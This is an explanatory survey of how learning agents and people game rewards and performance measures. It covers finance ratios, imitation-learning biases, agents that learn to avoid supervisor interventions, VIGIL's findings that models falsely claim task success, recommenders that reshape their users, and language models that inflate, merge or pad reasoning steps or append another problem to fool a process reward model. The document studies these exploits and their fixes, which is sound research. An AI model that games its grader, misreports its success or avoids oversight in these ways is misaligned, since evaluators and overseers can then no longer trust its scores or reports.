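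*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential-based form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The guarantee covers only the bonus, so if the original reward already favors extra steps, as in CoastRunners, potential-based shaping leaves that incentive in place.

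### Reward per unit of time or cost

Dividing reward by episode length makes sense when an agent repeats a task and time is scarce. Uribe Muriel and colleagues give the example of a game in which a win earns $1 and a loss costs $1. One policy always wins but needs 100 moves, so it earns 1 cent per move. Another wins only 60% of the time but takes 10 moves on average, so it earns an average of 20 cents per game, or 2 cents per move. In 1,000 moves, the first policy makes $10 and the second about $20. The first policy is still better for someone who will play just one game.

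The ratio is v/c, where v is the expected reward per episode and c is the expected moves, seconds or money used per episode. The pooled mean approaches this ratio over many episodes. Averaging the ratios of individual episodes would again favour short lucky games, so a player could raise that average by winning quickly and dragging out the losses.

A ratio is awkward to optimize because the value of one move depends on the rewards and costs of the whole episode. A result known as fractional programming removes this difficulty. Let ρ* be the highest ratio that any policy achieves, and suppose that every policy has a positive cost. Then v/c ≤ ρ* for every policy, and multiplying by c gives

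v − ρ*c ≤ 0.

The two sides are equal only for policies with the highest ratio. Maximizing v/c therefore has the same solutions as maximizing v − ρ*c, which is the total v minus a fixed charge of ρ* per unit of cost.

The table below applies this to the game and adds a third, hasty policy that wins 51% of the time in two moves. The ratio is 0.01 for the careful policy, 0.02 for the quick one and 0.01 for the hasty one, so the right charge is 0.02.

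| Charge per move | Careful (v = 1, c = 100) | Quick (v = 0.2, c = 10) | Hasty (v = 0.02, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | −4 | −0.3 | −0.08 |

The charge does not have to be exact in this example, since the quick policy ranks first for any charge between about 0.009 and 0.0225. Below that range the careful policy ranks first and the agent plays for too long, and above it the hasty policy ranks first. But if the agent may also decline to play, for a score of zero, declining is the best choice at any charge above 0.02. The same arithmetic determines when it is better to leave a question blank on a test that deducts points for wrong answers.

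ρ* is not known in advance, but a simple method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 can find it. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) restates the method. It starts with any charge, finds the best policy under that charge, sets the charge to the ratio this policy achieves, and repeats until the charge stops changing. In the game, the careful policy is best under a charge of 0, and its ratio is 0.01. Under a charge of 0.01, the quick policy is best, and its ratio is 0.02. The quick policy is still best under a charge of 0.02, so the search ends. After the first update, the charge never falls on its way to ρ*. Uribe Muriel and colleagues update the charge by a different rule, but they also hold it fixed while a standard learning algorithm finds the best policy. They describe the charge as a punishment for acting, which later rewards must make up for.

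This equivalence needs a denominator that is never zero and never changes sign. If some actions have zero cost, the accumulated cost can be zero and the ratio undefined. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) allows such actions by adding 1 to the accumulated cost, which makes no difference if the cost grows without limit. Its definition also ignores any finite initial part of a run, so an agent cannot benefit from a lucky start. This definition suits systems that run indefinitely, but real evaluations are finite.

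An agent can also have an excellent ratio and accomplish little. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, warn that a robot may maximize its reward per unit of cost by doing useless things. They therefore require the robot to keep returning to certain target locations forever. The robot can still meet this requirement while visiting the targets less and less often, so that the visits hardly affect its long-run ratio. Chen and colleagues instead look for a fixed policy whose ratio is within a chosen margin of the best. When every location is reachable from every other, they start with the most efficient policy and add a small, constant probability of following one that visits the targets. The robot then keeps visiting the targets at a steady rate and loses only a little efficiency.

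### How fund managers can raise a Sharpe ratio

William Sharpe introduced the Sharpe ratio in 1966 to assess mutual funds. It divides a fund's average excess return, the return above that of a safe investment, by the standard deviation of the fund's returns. A manager who knows the fund's record so far can choose how much risk to take next based on that record.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the best response to past luck. Let m be the fund's average excess return so far, S_h its Sharpe ratio so far, and S* the highest Sharpe ratio that the manager can expect from now on. If m is positive, the manager should aim for a future excess return of

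m × (1 + 1/S_h²) / (1 + 1/S*²).

In one setting, S* is 0.6 and past returns have a standard deviation of 15%. By this formula, a manager who has averaged 14% should aim for only about 8% afterwards, and one who has averaged 2% should aim for about 30%. A manager with a negative average should borrow to invest as much as possible, since a large enough bet makes the earlier returns negligible. If 40% of the period has passed, that manager can still expect a Sharpe ratio close to 0.43 for the whole period, however bad the start was. The manager who averaged 14% can expect about 0.73. Managers can therefore limit the damage from a poor start and keep much of the benefit of a good one, which gives them a reason to gamble early, even though none of this makes them any better at choosing investments.

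The evidence that managers do this is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study that found that mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and a later study of daily data that disputed that finding.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a simpler version, in which a manager has a lucky gain early in the period and then moves everything into risk-free investments. This protects the gain, but investors would probably be better off if the fund kept some risky assets. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated that it is not the best way to game the ratio either. Moving entirely to safe assets lowers the average for the whole period and usually increases the variance, because the later returns are so far below the early ones.

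A manager can also change the pattern of returns by selling options. The fund then collects steady fees but gives up its highest returns and takes a large loss if the market crashes. In one example, the best such strategy raised the expected Sharpe ratio from 0.631 to 0.748, and selling a single type of option raised it to 0.731. A short record looks even better if it ends before a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998 owed part of that ratio to such options. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

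The length of each reporting period also matters. For a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the strategy that maximizes the ratio throws away about 5% of the fund's return if the evaluator uses monthly figures, and more than 60% if the evaluator uses only annual figures.

Giving up unusually high returns can raise the Sharpe ratio because the ratio counts them as variation. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the record of an imaginary fund that could perfectly predict which companies in each industry would outperform the others. It earned about 64% a year between 1981 and 1999 and never had a losing year, but its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26. If the fund could have given up whatever it earned each year above its worst year's return, the ratio would have been infinite.

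### A manipulation-proof measure

The same four economists then looked for a measure without these weaknesses, in Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*. The journal version of 2007 reports that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. As Rácz summarizes the work, a manipulation-proof measure must meet four conditions:

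- It gives each fund a single score, so that funds can be ranked.
- The score depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
- A manager without special information cannot expect to gain by departing from the benchmark, but an informed manager can.
- The measure is consistent with the standard theory of prices in financial markets.

A measure meets them if it increases with every return, is concave, is time-separable and has the form of a power function. Concave means that each additional gain adds less than the one before, so extra risk with no extra return lowers the score. Time-separable means that the score adds up a separate contribution from each period. The resulting measure is

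Θ = 1/((1 − A)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + f_t))^(1−A)].

Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, f_t is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The parameter A sets how strongly the measure penalizes risk, and the studies that Rácz compares use values from 2 to 4. A score of 0.03 means the fund did as well as a riskless investment paying three percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate.

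Past periods contribute fixed amounts to the sum, so the measure does not reward changing exposure in response to luck. If the available investments have not changed, the same exposure maximizes the remaining contributions after a good year or a bad one. The measure also penalizes the rare, large losses that a variance-based score can miss, as *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* explains.

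This protection depends on honest returns. A manager can raise the score by reporting smoothed returns with the same average, although Rácz writes that this cannot improve it. With A = 2, a risk-free rate of zero and annual returns of +20% and −10%, the score is 2.8%. If the manager reports 5% in both years, the average is unchanged but the score rises to 4.9%, because a concave measure gives steadier returns a higher score.

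A companion statistic, the doubt ratio, can help to detect such reports by comparing the scores for A = 2 and A = 3:

Θ(2)/(Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2.

The doubt ratio is about 4.8 for the true returns in this example and infinite for the smoothed ones, whose score does not fall as A rises. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues found doubt ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds in 2010, and that other statistical tests flagged 80% of those funds as suspicious.

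The measure also works only if the number of periods is fixed. Suppose that a risky investment gains or loses 10% each year with equal probability, and that a safe investment returns nothing. With A = 2, a manager who holds the risky investment for two years has an expected score of −0.8%, which is worse than the zero from holding the safe one. If the manager instead closes the record after a good first year and continues for a second year only after a bad one, the expected score rises to +1.9%, as in the two-toss game.

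Several of the properties carry over to other averages. A score should rise whenever an event goes better, which is not always true of the Sharpe ratio. An agent without skill should not be able to raise its expected score above some default, which takes the place of the benchmark. Time-separability carries over if the list of events is fixed, or if the score is a total with a fixed charge for each event. It fails when the score is divided by a number of events that the agent chooses, because the value of continuing then depends on past luck. For example, one more success raises a record of one in two by 17 percentage points, but a record of nine in ten by less than one point.

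The other two properties are more specific to finance. Concavity makes no difference when each event can only succeed or fail, because any increasing function of two possible values ranks averages the same way. When rewards are graded, concavity favours steady results, which an evaluator may or may not want. The power function comes from the theory of financial markets and isn't needed for a success rate.

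Managers can game a bonus even when it is based on a manipulation-proof measure. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no predictive ability can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, and can capture a sizable share of the fees intended for better managers. The problem remains substantial even if the investor postpones payment, claws back bonuses or fines managers for poor results.

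## Experiments with simulated agents, robots and recommenders

Learning programs have found several of these advantages by trial and error. Some of the clearest early cases come from imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a designer-written reward.

### Learned rewards that favour staying or leaving

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the policy receives more reward the more its actions look like the expert's. Researchers commonly used one of two formulas for this reward, either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but an extra step adds to the policy's total reward under the first formula and subtracts from it under the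 second. When the discriminator cannot tell the policy from the expert, D is 1/2, and the reward for each further step is +0.69 or −0.69, respectively.

Many implementations also give the end of an episode a value of zero. A policy therefore loses by finishing if its rewards are all positive, and gains if they are all negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the resulting tendencies to prolong or end episodes survival bias and termination bias.

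*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) built two three-state tests from a simple example that Kostrikov and colleagues had used to demonstrate the problem in 2018. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert keeps alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert ends the episode. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. On a benchmark where the only aim is to keep a robot from falling over, the first two could appear to be excellent imitators just because they prolong episodes.

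Jena and colleagues calculated when stalling pays. Suppose that an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the policy can finish and collect R. It can also alternate wrong and right actions forever, which is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Stalling is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 50R.

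They then trained policies in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early through failure. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. The table gives the success rates.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
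|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned value for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit. The policy in the third row learned nothing about the expert and received a constant penalty at each step. It still solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty, so a perfect score on Empty is not evidence of imitation.

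The fourth row shows results for the remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed, which adds an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself, after the end of each episode and learns a reward for it. The reward for the last step then includes the discounted value of staying in that state forever. This replaces the arbitrary zero with a learned value, but every episode ends in the same absorbing state, whether the agent reached the goal or walked into lava. Jena and colleagues blame this shared state for the low scores in the last three columns. However, they tested their own version of the method, which learns only from the current policy's runs, while the original also reuses older data.

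Their remedy is the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 1/2, negative when it is below, and zero at 1/2. With an ideal discriminator that gives +R or −R, stalling one step from the goal has a return of −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than following the expert to the goal. This reward had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all five worlds. But each percentage comes from only 60 test runs, so its lead over the negative reward in GoToDoor is about two runs. The argument also relies on the ideal discriminator. If a real one recognizes most of the policy's actions early in training, most rewards will be negative, and ending the episode early can still give a higher return.

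### Ending an episode when a supervisor steps in

A person who supervises a robot can often stop it when it behaves unacceptably. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies how a policy can learn from such emergency stops. The policy first learns part of the task from demonstrations, then receives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise.

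A policy can reduce the number of interventions without doing the task. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, so it did not land. RIFT, the method Pronovost and colleagues propose, also rewards the policy for staying close to its original behaviour. In one set of tests, RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs and avoidance alone in 62%. When the interventions came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of runs, but avoidance alone succeeded in only 1%.

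Another experiment isolated the effect of ending the episode. The researchers set the reward for interventions to zero, so that this reward gave the policy no reason to change, but they still treated each intervention as the end of the episode. The policy learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this survival bias to the loss of all other rewards once the episode ends, which they say outweighs everything else.

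Their fix is to treat the intervention as a truncation instead of a termination. The difference lies in the target for the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Let e be 1 if an intervention occurred and 0 otherwise, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the next state. A termination sets the target to −e, as if nothing could follow. A truncation sets it to

−e + γV(s′),

so the future still counts even though the run has stopped.

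Suppose that V(s′) is 10 and γ is 0.99. Without an intervention, the target is 9.9. An intervention with a penalty of 1 lowers the target to −1 under termination, a drop of 10.9, but only to 8.9 under truncation, a drop of 1. Without a penalty, the target still falls by 9.9 under termination but doesn't change under truncation. If V(s′) were −10, termination would raise the target, and the policy would gain by getting itself stopped.

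Truncation is appropriate here because the task would have continued if the supervisor had not stepped in. It would be wrong for a crash, which ends the flight. Truncation also cannot supply the data that the rest of the run would have provided. When Pronovost and colleagues added false alarms to 90% of otherwise successful runs, RIFT's success rate fell from 99% to 91%, and with false alarms in 99% of them it fell to 61%. They attribute the decline to the policy no longer observing later states. All the supervisors were simulated, so the experiments don't show how the method would work with people, who may be less consistent.

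### Bonuses for re-entering a goal and for near misses

A policy can also prolong an episode to collect the same bonus repeatedly. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find where in a simulated building a given photograph was taken. An existing reward function gave 5 points for stopping within a metre of the goal and another 5 for facing it when stopping. It also rewarded progress towards the goal and, within a metre of it, turning towards it. It deducted 0.01 points for each step.

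The flaw was in the reward for turning. Inside the radius, an agent gained a point for each radian it turned towards the goal and lost a point for each radian it turned away. Outside, turning did not affect the reward. An agent could therefore enter, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back without losing points and enter again. A half-turn added up to 3.14 points, so a few repetitions could add more than the 10 points for finishing correctly. The agent learned to do this and never ended the episode. After 300 million training steps, its training reward rose sharply while its success rate and the efficiency of its paths fell.

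Yadav and colleagues corrected the reward with potential-based shaping. They defined an angle that equals the true angle to the goal inside the radius and π everywhere outside it, and rewarded the agent for reducing this angle. An agent that enters facing 60 degrees away from the goal gains 2.09 points, then gains another 1.05 by turning to face it. If the agent then leaves the radius, it loses all 3.14 points. An agent that stops while facing the goal keeps the bonus, so the bonus still depends on where the episode ends, but in a way that matches the task.

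With the corrected reward, the success rate of Yadav and colleagues' large pretrained agent rose from 76.5% to 82.0%. A score that also accounts for path length rose from 44.1% to 58.7%. These figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, so they understate how badly the exploiting agent performed by the end. For a smaller agent, the correction improved path efficiency but barely changed the success rate, which was 59.9% with the correction and 60.6% without it. Yadav and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the exploit because it becomes apparent only in larger experiments.

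In a robot-testing study, the unwanted repetition came from adding up risks. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated worker to provoke collisions so that they could find situations in which a factory robot would hit a worker. A collision scored 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds involved. A step without a collision scored e^(−d) if the robot was moving, where d is the distance between robot and worker, and zero if it was stationary. A near miss with a moving robot was therefore worth almost 1 point. The researchers did not count collisions as safety failures if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

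When the reward was the sum of these scores, the worker often stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot would restart, and stepped in front of it again. It could repeat this until the run reached its 30-second limit. Whether this gave a higher total reward than a collision depends on how many steps fit into a run, and the worker may simply have found near misses easier to learn. Huck and colleagues tried ending a run when the worker stayed in the robot's detection zone for too long, but this only reduced the problem.

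The researchers then replaced the sum with a maximum. The worker received no reward until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the run. Repeating a medium risk no longer added anything, and the researchers found no further cases of the exploit. Average computing time fell by between 19% and 61%, depending on the set-up. The worker trained on the maximum found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the worker trained on the sum did so in 19. The variety of collisions hardly changed. Of the 78 possible combinations of set-up and collision type across nine set-ups, the worker trained on the maximum found 62, the worker trained on the sum found 61 and random testing found 59.

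A maximum suits a search for the worst case, because one serious collision matters more than many near misses. It would be a poor measure of ordinary performance, because an agent that can keep trying will eventually get a lucky result, like the player who draws from ten arms and reports only the best.

### Agents that declare their own work complete

An agent that decides when an episode ends may also tell the evaluator whether it succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL, a benchmark that scores these two things separately. They gave 20 models from 2025 and early 2026 the same 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or opening a refrigerator. The models saw only a first-person camera view and received no confirmation that an action had worked. To end an episode themselves, they had to submit a report, such as "success", "fail" or,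 for a question about an object's state, "open" or "closed".

The first score, W, is the share of episodes that end with the required state of the world. The second, B, also requires a correct final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but submitted no report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving until it ran out of steps.

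Other models declared success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 650 episodes, and in 88% of these it had made no measurable progress. It declared success, truly or falsely, in about 800 episodes, compared with about 680 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who relied on these declarations would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4 higher, although its W was 25.2% and Gemini's was 57.7%.

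B does not fully solve this problem. It gives zero to any model that has not completed the task, whether the model admits failure or claims success, so a model that falsely claims success loses only the chance to keep working. The gap between W and B can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, partly because it rarely reached a state that it could fail to report. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports and missing reports separately.

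VIGIL also recalculated B as if every episode had ended with a report of "success". This raised InternVL3.5-38B from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 18.9% to 28.9%, but it lowered the score of each of the other eight models in the analysis. Missing reports were therefore a large part of the problem for those two models. VIGIL did not train models on either score, so the errors show poor judgement about when to stop or a habit of reporting by default, not necessarily a learned exploit.

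### Recommenders that change who they serve

A recommender system can influence which users return, and therefore which users its accuracy is measured on. If users whose clicks are hard to predict stop using the service, the system's measured accuracy rises even though its predictions haven't improved, just as an agent's average score rises when it declines hard tasks.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. It is a problem when the designer wanted better predictions but the system made its users easier to predict.

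A learner may fail to exploit this opportunity because its training rewards only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an extra layer of training could lead it to do so. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose earlier actions made its present task easier is then more likely to be copied, even if no learner plans ahead.

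In one simple test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 points per round and one that always defects gets −0.5, but an agent that values only the current reward should defect. Agents trained with the basic method defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short.

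Cooperation can also arise without the extra layer. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although they too counted only the current reward. Because an agent usually repeated its last action, it mostly received 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated and −0.5 for defecting after it had defected. This made cooperation look better than it was within a single round.

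The recommender experiment used a simulated news service with several types of users and articles. At each step, the simulation drew a user, with loyal types appearing more often. The recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on an article according to their interests. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic. The type's loyalty rose or fell depending on how much the article interested it. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. They ran 20 matched trials.

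Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the user base and users' interests faster, and it changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up almost the whole audience. Since faster learning might by itself cause faster change, the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts in both the user base and users' interests above about 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts below that level. The simulation had these shifts built in, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify them, but it does not measure how large they are on real platforms.

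The proposed mitigation, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the selection process is less likely to favour the one that made the change. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and replacement after every step. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender experiment, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that recommenders need other mitigations.

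## Training experiments with rewards per reasoning step and per tool call

A language model that solves a mathematics problem step by step determines how many steps it writes and where each one begins and ends. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models on rewards that depend on these steps, and the models learned to score higher by writing more steps, fewer steps or none.

### How step scores become one reward

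The simplest reward for a mathematics solution, called a verifiable reward, is 1 if the final answer matches a known answer and 0 if it doesn't. On a hard problem, every attempt may get 0, including those that are nearly correct. A process reward model (PRM) gives more detailed feedback by scoring each step.

Training a PRM requires labeled steps. PRM800K, the most widely used dataset, contains 800,000 labels written by human annotators but covers only about 12,000 problems. A cheaper method has a language model finish a partial solution several times, and labels the last step of that partial solution correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

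The PRM also needs a marker showing where each step ends. In the experiments below, the model being trained writes this marker, which is a pair of tags, a blank line or a heading symbol.

Suppose a PRM gives 1 to each correct step and 0 to each wrong one, and a solution has five steps, one of them wrong. The table compares three ways to combine the scores.

| How the model writes the solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
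|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one wrong | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Each correct step cut into four | 16 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Everything in one step, which the PRM marks wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything in one step, which the PRM marks correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a solution contains a mistake, splitting its correct steps into smaller ones raises the sum and the mean of the step rewards but not the minimum. Merging all the steps into one can raise the mean and the minimum, but only if the process reward model fails to detect the mistake.

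### Step inflation and step reduction

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed both tactics in the same model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model for mathematics, on several rewards built from one PRM. The PRM explained and marked each step, then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where k is the number of steps marked correct, n is the number of steps, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise.

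The reward and the average number of steps rose together throughout training. The model had learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. In one problem, the model had to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It took 19 steps in round 80 of training and 39 steps in round 270, and reached the same correct answer both times. Converting the numbers to base 10 took two steps in the earlier solution and nine in the later one.

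Adding correct steps raises k/n, the share of steps that are correct, without fixing the wrong ones. If four of five steps are correct, the share is 0.80. Splitting each correct step into four gives 16 correct steps out of 17, or 0.94. For a solution with k correct steps and m wrong ones, splitting each correct step into s pieces gives a share of sk/(sk + m), which approaches 1 as s grows. A solution with no wrong steps gains nothing, because its share is already 1.

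One step in the 39-step solution wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, and later steps discard it. The penalty for a step marked wrong is smaller in a longer solution. It is 0.4/39, or about 0.010, with 39 steps and about 0.021 with 19.

With the weight of 0.4, splitting adds only 0.056 to the reward in the five-step example, but training can still reinforce it as strongly as a correct answer when every attempt gets the same verdict. The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 solutions fail and half of them split their steps, the rewards are 0.32 and 0.376, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A group with eight right and eight wrong answers has the same advantages under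 a plain verifiable reward.

A second reward, which Rahman and colleagues adapted from earlier work, had the opposite effect. Each step received +1 if it was correct or −1 if it was wrong, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Each step of a correct five-step solution received 0.2, while a correct solution written as one step received 1 for that step. After an initial period, the model began to put its entire solution inside a single pair of tags.

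This happens partly because the method subtracts the average reward per step across the group. The division alone does not fully explain it, since the step rewards of a correct solution add up to 1 however many steps it has. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four. The five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After normalization, the single step has +2 and the other four have −0.5 each. Each step is then credited with its own value plus those of all later steps in its solution, so the four steps receive −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5. Training therefore reinforces the one-step solution and discourages the four-step one only because of how they are divided into steps.

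The PRM's lenient scoring also favored merging steps into a single block. The PRM processed the block as if it contained several steps but typically marked the first part correct, and the model received credit for that part. Merging would have been riskier if the PRM had reliably marked a block wrong for any mistake in it.

Rahman and colleagues also tried Selective Advantage, a reward that doesn't use a ratio of steps. It starts from the verdict on the whole solution, then reinforces only the steps marked correct in successful solutions and discourages only the steps marked wrong in failed ones. With no penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even longer. The PRM evaluated long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong. A long failed solution with few marked mistakes receives almost no penalty.

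The remedies were a penalty on the number of steps and, for the simplest reward, using only the final verdict. Rahman and colleagues do not give a formula for the penalty or compare accuracy with and without it. Average accuracy on three competition benchmarks was 44.0% with Selective Advantage, 41.2% with the reward divided by step count and 41.1% with the verdict alone. The reward with 0.4 × k/n did worst of the four. Accuracy was 38% with training on known correct answers. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so differences of about three points are weak evidence. Across six benchmarks, accuracy was 47.4% with the verdict alone, 43.9% with known answers and 34.5% before this stage of training.

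The model cannot easily raise the verdict by splitting steps, because the verdict is not divided by the number of steps. In an early version, however, the model could control which problem counted by adding text after its answer. It learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that problem instead. In one case, the model answered that a walk took 2.5 minutes, when the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward. With this PRM, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

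### Adding up step scores

When a reward sums the scores of reasoning steps, every extra step with a positive score raises it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) described an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of a process reward model's scores. Qwen learned to add short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji.

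In one solution, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The steps that followed included an emoji, which scored 0.20, and the words "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The PRM gave these steps low scores, but the scores were still positive, and the solution's total reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points, less than 40 steps at 0.13 each. On the MATH benchmark, the model's accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the summed PRM scores, it was 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

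Gao and colleagues added repetition to solutions by hand and tested two common remedies, normalizing the reward by length and subtracting a constant for each step. With enough copies of the last sentence, both could still score the padded solution above the original. Averaging the step scores fails if the repeated step scores above the average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.80, but repeating the last step ten more times raises the average to 0.88. Subtracting a constant doesn't prevent padding if the constant is smaller than the repeated step's score. If the constant is 0.5, each repetition of the last step still adds 0.4.

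They proposed two other corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, a step scoring 0.9 earns 0 and a step scoring 0.6 earns −0.2. No step can earn a positive amount, so padding cannot raise the total.

Delta rewards each step with its score minus the score of the next one, except for the final two. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and Delta gives nothing for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the terms in between cancel, much as they do with potential-based bonuses. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Adding later steps therefore cannot make an earlier step look better.

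Both corrections stopped the PRM from causing the collapse, but they improved little on training with only the reward for correct answers. When the model always chose its most likely next token, Clip reached 30.3% on MATH, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% without the PRM. With sampled answers, the combination reached 28.2%, compared with 27.1% without the PRM. The combination also helped five other models on most measures.

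Clip can favour writing fewer steps, just as the always-negative rewards in imitation learning can favour stopping early. The separate reward for a correct answer works against this, but only on problems the model has some chance of solving.

Other methods reward the change from one step to the next. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores a step by how much it changes the average accuracy. Using accuracy itself as the reward could not penalize a useless step, because accuracy is never negative. The changes over a solution add up to the final accuracy minus the initial one, regardless of the number of steps. However, most steps earn nothing because they leave accuracy unchanged, which slows learning. The method therefore adds to each step's reward part of any accuracy change in the next few steps, with smaller shares for more distant changes. This makes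 the reward less sparse, but several small steps can then earn credit for the same improvement, so the total may again depend on how the model divides its work.

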